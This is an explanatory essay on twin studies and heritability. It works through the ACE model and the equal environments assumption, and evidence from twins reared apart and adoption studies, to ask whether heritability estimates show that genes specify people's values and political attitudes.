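# What heritability estimates show about whether genes specify our values

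## What heritability measures and what it would take for genes to specify a value

Values are general aims that people consider worth pursuing, and people rank them differently. One person might put obedience and tradition near the top, while another puts personal freedom there. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as the death penalty or a church. Behaviour geneticists, who study how genetic differences between people relate to differences in behaviour, have measured both in twins for decades, with fairly consistent results. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of the published twin studies of human values, reports that in most studies, and for most values, identical twins resembled each other more closely than fraternal twins did.

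Researchers calculate heritability from the size of that gap. Many readers take a heritability well above zero as evidence that people are born with their values. Critics answer that the number has very little to do with what anyone is born with. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "heritability" itself, so the calculation needs explaining first.

### A ratio of variances

Variance measures how widely a trait spreads across a group. Take each person's distance from the group's average, square it, and average the squares. Four people who score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a questionnaire about respect for authority have an average of 5; the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. Heritability, written h², is the share of a trait's variance within one population that goes with genetic differences between its members:

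h² = variance that goes with genetic differences ÷ total variance

Heritability runs from 0 to 1, and a figure for one population may not hold in another. Byrnes, in the introductory essay *Heritability*, suggests imagining that everybody in the world had the same DNA and asking how much of the present variation would be left. Eye colour would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language exactly as much as it does now. The heritability of these traits in the world's population is therefore high, middling and zero, respectively.

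Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, trace the technical sense of "heritability" to *Animal Breeding Plans*, a 1937 book by J. L. Lush, who wanted to quantify how predictably a trait passes from parent to offspring. Before that, "heritable" meant "hereditary", and most people still understand it that way. Moore and Shenk think that confusing the two senses does enormous damage and that the measure has little value except in rare cases. That seems too strong, since heritability really helps in guessing an adult's traits from those of the biological parents, one of the uses Byrnes discusses. But they are right that the definition refers to differences between people, not to how any one person comes to have the trait.

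### From twin correlations to A, C and E

Nobody can give a whole population the same DNA, so twins are the nearest available substitute. Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins develop from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins develop from two eggs and, like other full siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The classical twin design compares how alike identical twins are with how alike fraternal twins are when both twins in each pair grow up in the same home.

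Researchers measure how alike twins are with a correlation, r, which is 1 when their scores match perfectly and 0 when knowing one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's. This correlation equals the share of the trait's variance that the twins have in common. In the ACE model, researchers scale the total variance to 1 and split it into three parts. A stands for additive genetic effects, the summed influence of many gene variants that each raise or lower the trait by a fixed amount. C stands for the common environment, which is whatever besides genes makes siblings in one home alike. E is everything else, including measurement error.

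Identical twins have all of A in common, and all of C. Fraternal twins also have all of C in common, but only half of A. The half comes from the way inheritance works. At any place in the genome a mother carries two copies and passes on one, so two of her children receive the same copy half the time, and the same goes for the father. If the effects of the variants simply add up, and if the parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers, half of the additive variance is common to the pair. That gives two equations:

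rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting one from the other removes C and leaves ½A, so A is twice the gap between the correlations. Putting A back into the equation for identical twins gives C, and E is whatever keeps identical twins from matching perfectly:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire about respect for authority correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.40. Then additive genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variance in scores (A = 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40), differences between homes with 20% (C = 2 × 0.40 − 0.60 = 0.20), and other differences with the remaining 40% (E = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40). The heritability of respect for authority in this population is therefore 40%.

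None of these figures applies to a single person. Nobody in the example gets two-fifths of their respect for authority from genes, just as nobody gets a certain number of inches of height from genes and the rest from food. Much of E may also be measurement error rather than the effect of life experience. If people's scores on the same questionnaire, taken twice a few weeks apart, correlated at only 0.80, measurement error would account for 0.20 of the variance, which is half of E. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), a large review discussed below, notes that few twin studies report such a repeat correlation alongside their heritability estimates.

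The model estimates three unknowns from two correlations and the rule that the parts add up to 1. This leaves no data to check its assumptions, so it gives an answer whether or not they hold. The only sign of a problem is an impossible estimate. With correlations of 0.60 and 0.25, for example, A comes to 0.70 and C to −0.10, but a share of variance cannot be negative. In such cases researchers usually drop C and add D, which stands for non-additive genetic effects, those that depend on combinations of variants. Byrnes explains why these effects lower the estimate of C. Fraternal twins match at any one gene about half the time, so they match at two given genes only about a quarter of the time. An effect that depends on both genes therefore makes identical twins much more alike but fraternal twins only slightly more alike.

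Polderman and colleagues point out that twin correlations alone cannot yield both C and D, so even a sensible-looking estimate can be wrong. An additive share of 0.40 and a C of 0.20 would produce the correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. An additive share of 0.25, a non-additive share (D) of 0.10 and a C of 0.25 would produce the same correlations, if fraternal twins have a quarter of the non-additive part in common. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.60, and fraternal twins at 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.40. The total genetic share would be 0.35 instead of 0.40, which is a small difference. Other departures from the model can cause larger errors, especially if identical twins lead more similar lives than fraternal twins for reasons other than their own genes.

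### How heritable values turn out to be

Polderman and colleagues gathered virtually every classical twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 2,748 publications and 17,804 traits. The average reported heritability was 0.49 across all traits, but it was lower for social values. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) cites the meta-analysis for an average of 0.313 over 35 studies of social values, with a standard error of 0.019. Polderman and colleagues list social values among the three domains with the lowest heritabilities, and they estimate the shared environment's contribution at 0.27, one of the higher figures in their collection. On these averages, the home that twins share accounts for nearly as much of the variation in social values as genetic differences do.

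The heritability estimate of 0.31 looks less reliable beside the twin correlations that Polderman and colleagues report for the same domain, which are 0.49 for identical twins and 0.41 for fraternal twins. Applying the formulas to these correlations gives A = 0.16, C = 0.33 and E = 0.51. This heritability is about half the 0.31 estimate, and shared environment accounts for about twice as much of the variance as genes do.

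Chance alone could easily produce the gap between the reported heritability of 0.31 and the 0.16 calculated from the twin correlations. The average correlation for fraternal twins has a standard error of 0.06, and because the formula doubles the difference between the two averages, the 0.16 has a standard error of roughly 0.14 (treating the averages as independent). The reported 0.31 is only a little more than one standard error higher. Polderman and colleagues describe a mismatch across all traits, where the correlations give 0.60 and the reported heritability is 0.49. They attribute it to the way researchers choose between C and D study by study, which lowers reported heritabilities. For social values, the reported figure is the higher one, so a likelier explanation seems to be that the two averages come from different sets of traits, 120 for identical twins and only 45 for fraternal twins.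 A fair summary is that the heritability of social values averages about 0.3, perhaps less.

Estimates from single studies vary widely around any such average. *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the portrait values questionnaire* summarises earlier findings, including a 1992 study by Keller and colleagues of work values in twins who grew up apart, with heritabilities from 18% for altruism to 56% for achievement. It also cites a 1990 study by Waller and colleagues that put measures of religious interests, attitudes and values between 41% and 52%. *Beyond culture and the family* gives a range of 24.5% to 85.7%, but only for estimates that reached statistical significance, which tends to exclude low ones.

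### Arms, languages and divorces

Even if the 40% estimate in the running example is exactly right and every assumption behind it holds, it does not follow that genes specify respect for authority. Byrnes gives examples that show the difference between heritability and genetic specification.

Genes make a human embryo grow two arms, without instruction or practice, in any womb where it can develop at all. Yet the number of arms has a low heritability, because nearly everybody has two and the few exceptions come mostly from accidents. If all people had the same DNA, the number of arms would vary only a little less than it does now. A trait can therefore be about as genetic as any trait and still have a heritability near zero.

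People's native languages differ enormously, but any worldwide correlation between those differences and genetic differences would disappear if children were moved around. A baby adopted by a family in another country grows up speaking that family's language. Learning any language requires a human brain, which depends heavily on the genome. But all of these babies have such a brain, so it adds nothing to the variance and does not contribute to heritability.

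Twin researchers have studied the heritability of divorce since at least McGue and Lykken (1992), which *Variation in Heritability of Educational Attainment* cites among studies of outcomes that people once thought primarily social. Byrnes counts divorce as heritable too, and suggests that it results partly from things like personality and looks. But divorce is a legal procedure, which no gene could contain, and nobody could divorce in a country whose law did not allow it, whatever their DNA. Genetic differences make some people more likely to quarrel or to seek other partners, and under particular laws and customs, some of that behaviour leads to divorce.

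The cases work because heritability depends only on what varies. Moore and Shenk illustrate this with a neighbourhood where some houses burn down. Every house there has combustible wood and flammable paint, but only some have space heaters. Comparing the burnt houses with the others would show that heaters account for all the variation in fires. Across the river, where the builders used aluminium and fire-retardant paint, people have just as many heaters but no house can catch fire. The wood also helped cause the fires in the first neighbourhood, but comparing houses there could not show this because they all had it.

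Genes that all humans share may do a great deal to shape what people care about, such as their children, without contributing to heritability. Heritability estimates do provide information about genes that vary between people. If the assumptions of the twin design hold, a gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins means that some genetic differences affect the outcome by *some* route. Moore and Shenk would reply that nobody should have doubted this, since genes influence the development of every trait.

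Genes can affect a trait indirectly, including through other people. Card and colleagues warn that even an unbiased heritability estimate need not indicate a direct genetic effect, because it may reflect how the parents' genes affected the child's surroundings. Using US administrative records on the earnings of 44,500 pairs of twins, they estimated a heritability of 0.21 for the pay premium that an employer gives to all its workers. When they left out pairs who worked for the same employer, the estimate fell to 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. Some twins seem to have followed each other into the same firm. Economists noticed the problem because a firm's pay policy is so unlikely to be in a worker's genes. Genes could more plausibly specify a moral or religious value, so the same mistake would be easier to miss there.

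### Three readings of "this value is heritable"

Someone who hears that respect for authority is 40% heritable can take the sentence in at least three ways, and they are far apart.

On the *specification* reading, the genome fixes what a person values, so the value would form in any environment that allows normal growth, as arms do. If the genome specified a value the same way in everybody, as it does with arms, people would hardly differ in it, and its heritability would be close to zero. A high heritability can therefore support only the more limited claim that genetic differences between people specify different values in them, for example that one man's genome makes him respect authority and his neighbour's does not.

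On the *sensitivity* reading, genes fix how strongly a person reacts to certain things, and the value comes from what that person then lives through. A child who frightens easily and finds great relief in clear rules may come to value order if the adults around them provide it. The child's genes shaped the fear and relief, and the home, school or church supplied the content of the value. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) suggest a related idea in their twin study *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* They write that the link between genes and attitudes "may not involve specific attitudes as much as the flexibility of ...". Genetic differences would then influence whether a person tends toward fixed judgements, such as that abortion is always wrong, or toward judgements that depend on the circumstances.

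On the *by-product* reading, values are heritable in the way divorce is. Genetic differences affect health, looks, height, talkativeness, skill at school and many other traits. These traits make a person more likely to have some friends, jobs and experiences than others, and those in turn shape the person's values. No particular brain system would be responsible for a value, and the same traits would lead to different values in a different society.

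A single pair of twin correlations cannot show whether genes specify a value or only influence a trait that leads people to it. In a country where one church is the usual source of comfort for anxious people, identical twins would tend to be equally anxious, and so alike in whether they turn to the church. Fraternal twins would differ more often. Devoutness could then easily show correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins, even if no genetic variant in the population specified religious belief. The twins may share the content of a belief as well as a mood, but this doesn't show that genes specify the belief, because both twins had the same few beliefs available to them.

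Better evidence would come from identical twins who grew up in very different societies, and so were exposed to different values, if researchers could find enough of them. Specification predicts that the twins would still hold the same values. The sensitivity reading predicts that they would be alike in fearfulness or need for order, and perhaps in how fervently they held their convictions, but that the convictions themselves would differ. The by-product reading predicts that they would be alike in body and ability but would agree in values little more than chance would produce. Existing studies of twins who grew up apart are less helpful here, because twins raised in different homes in one country still share its language, laws and churches.

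A similar test is possible with DNA. Suppose that certain variants are associated with respect for authority in one country. If genes specify this value, the association should have the same direction in other countries. If the variants act through sensitivities, the direction may depend on what local adults teach, so variants associated with obedience in one place may be associated with revolutionary zeal in another. If they act through a long chain of social accidents, the association should fade or change whenever institutions change.

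Ordinary twins can also help if researchers measure more than one trait. They correlate one twin's fearfulness with the *other* twin's respect for authority, separately for identical and fraternal pairs, and double the difference as before. The result estimates how much the genetic influences on the two traits overlap. If the correlations are 0.20 for identical pairs and 0.10 for fraternal pairs, and both traits have a heritability of 0.40, the genetic covariance is 2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.20. Dividing by √(0.40 × 0.40) gives a genetic correlation of 0.50. Its square, 0.25, is the fraction of the genetic variance in respect for authority that is shared with fearfulness, which comes to 0.10 of the 0.40 heritability.

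If a few emotional traits accounted for most of the 0.40 heritability, that would considerably strengthen the sensitivity reading. If dozens of unrelated traits each accounted for a small part, that would favour the by-product reading. If genes specify the value, a large part should remain that no other trait accounts for. Finding this remainder would be only weak evidence for specification, because a sensitivity that nobody had measured would leave the same remainder. An overlap between fearfulness and reverence for authority also wouldn't show which came first, since people who learn to revere authority may also learn to be afraid. To find out, researchers need to measure fearfulness in infancy, before the child has any view of authority.

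## The equal environments assumption

The twin method attributes the whole gap between the identical and fraternal correlations to genes, because identical twins share more DNA. But identical twins also have more similar experiences. Joseph (2013), in *The Use of the Classical Twin Method*, quotes the twin researcher John Loehlin, who reported in the 1970s that identical twins dressed alike, played together and were together at school more often than fraternal twins. Loehlin added that almost everybody who had looked into it had found the same. Joseph, a psychologist who has criticised twin research since the 1990s, concludes that nobody should draw genetic conclusions from twin studies of behaviour. Most twin researchers reply that the method doesn't require the two kinds of twins to lead equally similar lives, only that their environments be equally similar in ways that affect the trait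 being studied.

### What the assumption requires

The equal environments assumption is that identical twins share trait-relevant environments no more than fraternal twins do, except where their genes cause them to. Trait-relevant environments are experiences that affect the trait under study. In a study of respect for authority, it would not matter if identical twins wore matching jumpers more often than fraternal twins, provided jumpers have no effect on that trait, but it might matter if they more often attended the same Sunday school.

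The equal environments assumption still holds when twins' genes lead others to treat them alike. Suppose two identical twin boys are both restless, and their teachers scold them both. Each boy's own restlessness provoked the scolding, and a boy with the same genes but no twin would have been scolded too. If the scolding then lowers the boys' respect for authority, their genes affected the outcome through the teachers, which behaviour geneticists call evocative gene-environment correlation. The resulting similarity belongs in the heritability estimate.

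Suppose that parents send two identical girls to the same Sunday school class because everybody thinks of them as a unit, not because of anything either girl did. The neighbours let their fraternal daughters go separate ways. If the class makes the identical girls equally devout, the formulas wrongly count that similarity as genetic. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, a recent twin study, states the general rule: more similar experience biases the genetic estimate upward if the similarity has environmental causes, but does not violate the assumption if it has genetic causes.

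A rough way to tell whether an experience's effects belong in a heritability estimate is to ask whether the child would have had the same experience without the twin. Heritability describes a population in which most people have no twin, so effects that depend on having one don't belong. The check also helps with looks, which are a confusing case because identical twins look alike for genetic reasons. If adults smile more at a pretty child, they would do so whether or not she had a twin, so the effects of their smiles can count toward heritability. Being mistaken for her sister depends on having a twin, so its effects should be left out.

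Early twin researchers defined the assumption more broadly. Nearly all the definitions Joseph collects from the 1920s to the 1960s require identical and fraternal twins to have equally similar environments. By the 1960s the evidence was against this. In 1966 the schizophrenia researchers Gottesman and Shields wrote that only differences with a demonstrated role in causing schizophrenia would count against the assumption. Joseph regards the change as a way of saving the method, but the algebra requires only the narrower version. His complaint about the burden of proof is fairer. Under Gottesman and Shields's wording, a twin study is sound until a critic demonstrates a relevant difference, and it isn't obvious why critics should have to do that.

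### What a violation does to the estimate

Let δ stand for whatever extra similarity identical twins have for reasons other than their own genes. The two equations become:

rMZ = A + C + δ

rDZ = ½A + C

If more similar environments raise the identical-twin correlation by δ, the usual formula for heritability gives 2(rMZ − rDZ) = A + 2δ, so the estimate is too high by 2δ. The estimate of shared environment, 2rDZ − rMZ, equals C − δ, and the estimate of unshared environment, 1 − rMZ, is also too low by δ.

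Suppose that δ was 0.05 in the running example, where the correlations were 0.60 and 0.40. Without it, the identical twins would have correlated at 0.55, and the true shares would have been 0.30 for genes, 0.25 for the shared environment and 0.45 for everything else. The violation would therefore have raised the estimated genetic share from 0.30 to 0.40. If genes had no influence, δ would have to be 0.20 to produce the same estimate.

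The same δ makes up a larger share of the heritability estimate when the identical and fraternal correlations are close. Polderman and colleagues' average correlations for social values were 0.49 for identical twins and 0.41 for fraternal twins, so a δ of 0.08 would account for all of the difference. Felson (2014), in *What can we learn from twin studies*, also mentions that identical twins may be content to be alike while fraternal twins try to set themselves apart. If so, the fraternal correlation is too low, and the heritability estimate is too high by twice that error.

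### Joseph's charge of circularity

Joseph's main objection is that the exception for genes makes the defence circular. Twin researchers set out to show that identical twins behave alike because of their genes. When critics point out that these twins also have more similar surroundings, the researchers answer that the twins' genes make them behave alike and that this behaviour creates the similar surroundings, which assumes what the research was meant to show.

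His best example is a 1993 study by William True and colleagues of post-traumatic stress in combat veterans. Combat can cause the disorder, and identical twins had more similar combat experiences than fraternal twins, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.17. True and colleagues took this to mean that inherited factors raise the chance of exposure to trauma. Men with certain genes may tend to volunteer for dangerous duty, but identical brothers may also be more inclined to enlist together, and the correlations would look the same either way.

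Joseph also argues that behaviour geneticists judge twin studies more leniently than family studies. They agree that a trait running in families does not prove that genes influence it, because relatives share homes as well as DNA. They do not dismiss this problem by arguing that relatives created their shared homes through their genes, or by demanding proof that the homes were relevant to the trait. He thinks they should not use these arguments to defend twin studies either.

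The twin study by Alford and colleagues drew similar objections in political science. According to Joseph, a 2007 critique by Suhay, Kalmoe and McDermott argued that identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do and have more similar experiences, treatment and environments in the womb. *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, a reply to Alford and colleagues, reviewed the tests they had cited in support of the assumption, judged them weak and found that much of the evidence from them pointed to violations.

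The charge of circularity is partly right. Researchers cannot tell from a gap between twin correlations alone whether similar genes or similar treatment produced it, and repeating that the twins "create their own environment" adds no evidence. But they can get other evidence by comparing identical pairs who shared a great deal with identical pairs who shared little, studying twins who grew up apart, or studying adopted children instead of twins. Joseph also asks too much when he says that environmental factors must explain virtually none of the gap. The assumption would need that to be strictly true, but an estimate with a δ of 0.02 is still usable if researchers know roughly how large δ is, which the tests below are meant to estimate.

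### Tests on twins who grew up together

Some identical pairs share a bedroom, a classroom and a set of friends for years, and others don't. If shared experience makes twins alike, the pairs who shared more should match more closely. Differences in genetic similarity can't explain such a result, because all identical pairs share practically all their DNA.

Loehlin and Robert Nichols ran the most cited test of this kind in 1976, on American high-school twins who had taken a scholarship examination in 1962. They asked parents how similarly they had treated their twins, and correlated differences in treatment with differences in personality, interests and test scores. The correlations averaged about 0.035, and Loehlin and Nichols concluded that the assumption was sound in practice. Joseph suspected that parents do not like to admit treating their children differently. Felson, a sociologist,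 therefore went back to the data and used the twins' own reports, which Loehlin and Nichols had collected but not analysed. The average correlation rose to 0.06, and to about 0.09 when he combined the reports into one measure. The associations were still weak, but better measurement had more than doubled them.

Felson also counted the results of 25 studies that had tested the assumption. About 11% of their findings were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected from chance alone. Most of the outcomes were psychological or medical, and few were values or attitudes.

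Littvay (2012), in *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption*, used data from the Minnesota Twins Political Survey to test whether sharing a bedroom, friends or classes, or dressing alike, affected heritability estimates for political attitudes. He found significant violations in 5% of his models, the rate expected by chance if there were none. The violations raised some estimates and lowered others, and he found no sensible explanation for why they affected some attitudes and not others. Littvay argues that critics should propose specific mechanisms that researchers can test.

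His result makes a large bias from shared rooms and clothes unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because small biases are hard to detect in samples of a few hundred pairs. *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method* objects that tests of the assumption for mental disorders have relied on things like physical resemblance and matching clothes, which nobody has linked to the disorders. The same objection has some force here, since sharing a bedroom is not an obvious cause of views on immigration, whereas sharing friends might be.

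Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012), in *Biology, Ideology, and Epistemology*, took up the critics' case directly, using 356 identical and 240 fraternal pairs from a Minnesota registry, all born between 1947 and 1956. They measured ideology with a version of the Wilson–Patterson index, which gives people short phrases and asks how they feel about each one. (The original 1968 version included "socialism", "bible truth" and "pyjama parties".) Then they compared twins who had shared more with twins who had shared less. Joseph reproduces the correlations for two of the questions:

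| Growing up, the twins... | Identical pairs | Fraternal pairs | Twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| always shared a bedroom | 0.67 (262 pairs) | 0.48 (141 pairs) | 0.38 |
| shared one less often or never | 0.71 (42 pairs) | 0.17 (41 pairs) | 1.08 |
| always or usually had the same friends | 0.67 (255 pairs) | 0.46 (101 pairs) | 0.42 |
| had the same friends less often or never | 0.46 (32 pairs) | 0.17 (72 pairs) | 0.58 |

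Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in every row, so shared bedrooms and friends cannot be the whole explanation. Smith and colleagues accordingly reported little support for the claim that ideological similarity between twins has exclusively environmental causes. (The heritability of 1.08 is impossible, and shows how unreliable groups of about 40 pairs are.)

The results for fraternal twins are more of a problem for the method. Their ideologies correlated at 0.46 if they had usually had the same friends and at 0.17 if they had not. Among identical twins, 89% of pairs had usually had the same friends, compared with 58% of fraternal pairs. If the fraternal percentage had also been 89%, averaging the correlations in the table suggests that the overall fraternal correlation would have been about 0.43 instead of 0.34. The heritability of ideology would then drop from about 0.61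 to 0.44, which corresponds to a δ of almost 0.09.

This calculation is rough. The gap between 0.46 and 0.17 is only about twice its standard error, and cause and effect may run the other way, since fraternal twins who already think alike may keep the same friends. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that ideological similarity could lead twins to stay in contact. They still concede that the fraternal results give some support to those who take heritability estimates "with a grain of salt".

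Joseph is more critical of Smith and colleagues. He points out that they wrongly grouped twins who "usually" shared a bedroom with twins who never did. He also objects to their argument that political scientists should pay more attention to biology even if the critics are wholly right. They reasoned that the way people treat twins because of their looks, and the conditions twins share in the womb, are also biological. Joseph replies that this confuses biological causes with genetic ones, and he has a point, because a shared womb counts as part of the environment for the purposes of heritability.

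His strongest criticism is that questions about bedrooms and clothes miss the special relationship between identical twins, for which he cites older studies. In a 1967 Norwegian study, Einar Kringlen rated 65% of identical pairs and 17% of fraternal pairs as extremely close, and found childhood identity confusion in 90% of identical pairs and 10% of fraternal pairs. In a 1990 Australian study, parents had treated the twins as two individuals in 83% of fraternal pairs but only 55% of identical pairs. Twins who share an identity this closely may well end up with the same politics.

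Felson's main study comes closest to answering this, because he measured closeness as well as shared time. He used a national survey of American twins aged 25 to 74 and chose 32 outcomes, from height to religious belief, for which there was earlier evidence of genetic influence. He scored each pair on how similar their childhoods had been, how much of their lives they had lived together, how often they met, how well they understood each other, how much they relied on each other, and how often they asked each other for advice. Identical twins scored higher than fraternal twins on every measure. He then estimated the heritability of each outcome with and without adjusting for these scores.

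Heritability fell at least slightly for 28 of the 32 outcomes, but the drop was statistically significant only for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and low moods. Its heritability fell from 0.40 to 0.28, and the drop was far from significant in a second round of the survey. Leaving out neuroticism, the average reduction was 14%. When Felson simulated the same analysis 10,000 times on data in which shared experience had no effect, the reductions averaged about 7%. In the real data, heritability fell by a tenth or more for 19 outcomes, and none of the simulations produced that many. He concluded that the assumption is probably not strictly true for most outcomes and that the resulting bias is probably modest.

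Measures close to values did not stand out from the others. Heritability fell relatively far for religious attendance, personal religiosity, racial prejudice and people's sense of obligation to vote, volunteer and help others. It fell less for biblical literalism and the belief that people should stick to one faith. Felson attributes such variation to chance because the results from the two rounds of the survey matched only weakly.

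A 14% reduction would lower the estimate in the running example from 0.40 to about 0.34, which implies a δ of about 0.03. The true bias could be smaller, because the adjustment also removes similarity caused by the twins' own genes, as when two sociable twins see a lot of each other. It could also be larger, because a few questions about trust and advice may not capture the bond that Joseph describes.

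### Twins who are wrong about their type

Doctors and parents sometimes misjudge twins at birth, so some identical twins grow up believing they are fraternal. Conley and Rauscher (2011), in *The Equal Environments Assumption in the Post-Genomic Age*, treated these twins as a natural experiment because they have the genes of identical twins but, at least partly, the upbringing of fraternal twins. If treating identical twins as identical makes them more alike, then those whom everybody takes for fraternal should be less alike than other identical twins.

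*Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors* describes one sample of infants in which parents mistook 220 of 749 identical twins (29%) for fraternal when the twins were eight months old.

Conley, Rauscher and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability and the Equal Environments Assumption*, carried out the test for height, body mass index, depression, attention deficit disorder and school grades. Felson lists their samples as a national study of American adolescents, the Swedish Twin Registry and a Minnesota family study. Felson calls this the most thorough study of twins who are mistaken about whether they are identical, and reports that identical twins who believed they were fraternal were no less alike than those who knew they were identical, and were more alike for some outcomes.

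This is good evidence against a large effect of the label "identical". The design also avoids part of the circularity problem, because a mistake made at birth mostly precedes anything the twins do to shape their surroundings. It leaves open the effect of the twins' relationship, because identical twins who believe they are fraternal still look very much alike, and presumably many are as close as other identical twins. None of the five outcomes is a value or an attitude.

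### Twins who grew up apart, and adopted children

Twins raised in separate homes grow up with different parents, bedrooms and schools, and usually have few chances to copy each other. If their homes are no more alike than those of strangers, C and δ both disappear, and the correlation between identical twins raised apart is an estimate of heritability without doubling.

The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart is the best-known attempt to avoid the equal environments assumption. Bouchard (1990) reported on more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets, who each took a week of tests. In personality, interests and social attitudes, identical twins who grew up apart were about as similar as identical twins who grew up together.

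In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* (1990), Waller and colleagues gave five scales measuring religiousness to 53 identical and 31 fraternal twin pairs raised apart. They also gave two of the scales to 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs raised together. In their models, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variance in all five measures. Vance (2010) cites a later analysis of separated Minnesota twins by Bouchard and colleagues, in which additive genetic effects accounted for 43% of the variance in intrinsic religiousness (faith as an end in itself) and 39% in extrinsic religiousness (faith as a means to things like company or comfort).

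McGue, Bouchard and colleagues (2003) tested 345 people from the same project, including twins, spouses and friends, and argued in *Evidence for the construct validity and heritability of the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale* that the scale measures a real and heritable trait. Joseph quotes Bouchard and colleagues' admission that the scale's format struck many psychologists as "of doubtful validity". They used it partly because it was short.

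These results fit estimates from ordinary twins, which supports the method, but they are imprecise. With 53 pairs and a correlation of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The Minnesota researchers recruited through advertisements, as Felson notes, and many of the twins had met before the study. Joseph suspects that twins who volunteered were more alike than those who did not. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, adds that the calculation makes its own assumption, that the twins' separate homes were uncorrelated. If agencies or relatives placed both twins in churchgoing families, some of the similarity in religion would come from the homes.

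Bouchard's finding on attitudes is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. If identical twins raised apart are as alike as those raised together, the shared home adds nothing to their similarity. Yet Polderman and colleagues estimated the shared environment's contribution to social values at 0.27. This mismatch could arise if the twins raised apart volunteered because they were alike, or if they grew up in similar homes.

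Adoption studies do not use twins. Adopted children share a home but not genes with their adoptive parents, while children raised by their biological parents share both. If biological children resemble their parents more than adopted children resemble their adoptive parents, the difference suggests genetic transmission. Any resemblance between adopted children and their adoptive parents means the home has some effect.

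In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. For most of the seven political attitudes they measured, they found significant transmission from both parents, through both genes and the home environment. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the parental home were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. The genetic effects are probably the best single reason to think that heritable differences in attitudes are not just a product of how people treat identical twins. The effects of the parental home count against the idea that homes have no lasting influence on attitudes.

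Adoption studies have problems too. Agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoptive homes vary less than homes in general, and Felson notes that agencies may also match children to families in ways that bias the genetic estimate upward. Adoption studies also disagree. In the Texas Adoption Study, the personalities of 17-year-olds resembled those of the biological mothers who had given them up days after birth, and not those of their adoptive mothers. But Joseph cites a 1998 study by Robert Plomin and colleagues in which the personality scores of birth parents and 240 children they had given up correlated at 0.01. If additive genetic effects accounted for 40% of the variation, the expected correlation would be about 0.20, because a parent passes on half of those effects.

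### Twins who influence each other

Twins may also become alike because one persuades the other, or because both prefer to do things together, even if other people treat identical and fraternal twins the same way. This is easy to confuse with the other violations of the assumption, but it produces different patterns in the data, and Card and colleagues found some of them in American earnings records.

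The records do not identify which twins are identical, so Card and colleagues compared same-sex twins with opposite-sex twins. Opposite-sex twins are always fraternal, while about 59% of the same-sex pairs in their data were identical. Earnings correlated at 0.54 for same-sex twins and 0.32 for opposite-sex twins. Some of that gap could come from families raising boys and girls differently, so they subtracted the corresponding gap between same-sex and opposite-sex siblings who were not twins, 0.39 against 0.27, which left 0.105. Identical twins share an extra half of the additive genetic variance, and only 59% of the same-sex pairs were identical, so dividing 0.105 by 0.59 × ½ gives a heritability of 0.36.

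Card and colleagues then found that both twins had worked for the same firm in 11.4% of same-sex twin pairs, compared with 5.7% of ordinary same-sex sibling pairs and 3.8% of opposite-sex twin pairs. Two people at the same firm receive the same firm pay premium, so a wish to work together would look like a genetic influence on pay. When they dropped all pairs who had shared an employer, the heritability of earnings fell from 0.36 to 0.31, that of the firm premium from 0.21 to 0.07, and that of the industry premium from 0.26 to 0.12.

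The lower figures may be slightly too low. Some twins presumably join the same employer separately because they have similar talents and tastes, and excluding them removes genetic similarity as well as the twins' influence on each other. Card and colleagues prefer the lower figures, arguing that twins have nongenetic reasons to work together. They suspect that even these figures may be too high, since twins can also influence each other's schooling.

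They did not measure attitudes, so applying the lesson to attitudes requires inference. Still, twins seem at least as likely to influence each other's attitudes. Taking a job at a twin's firm requires a vacancy and often a move, while adopting a twin's opinion of the death penalty requires only a conversation. Identical twins are on average closer than fraternal twins and have more of those conversations. Researchers can use payroll records to find and drop pairs who ended up at the same firm, but they have no record of the pairs in which one twin persuaded the other.

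Influence between twins inflates the heritability estimate only when it is sufficiently stronger between identical twins. In the example above, the correlations without any influence would be 0.55 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins, and the true heritability is 0.30. Suppose that each twin's attitude moves by a tenth of a point for every point by which the other twin's attitude differs from the average. If this influence is equally strong in both types of twins, the correlations rise to about 0.67 and 0.55, and the heritability estimate falls to 0.24, because the influence makes both types more alike and so looks like shared environment. If fraternal twins influence each other only half as strongly as identical twins do, their correlation reaches only 0.48, and the estimate rises to 0.39.

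Evidence on religion suggests that both patterns are realistic. *Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (1990) reports that nongenetic effects on affiliation were much greater in twins who lived together, and that a moderate genetic effect appeared in women only when the twins lived apart. Living together seems to have masked this effect. Felson expected the opposite error for churchgoing, since identical twins are more likely to attend services together, but his adjustments did not reduce the heritability of churchgoing more than that of other outcomes.

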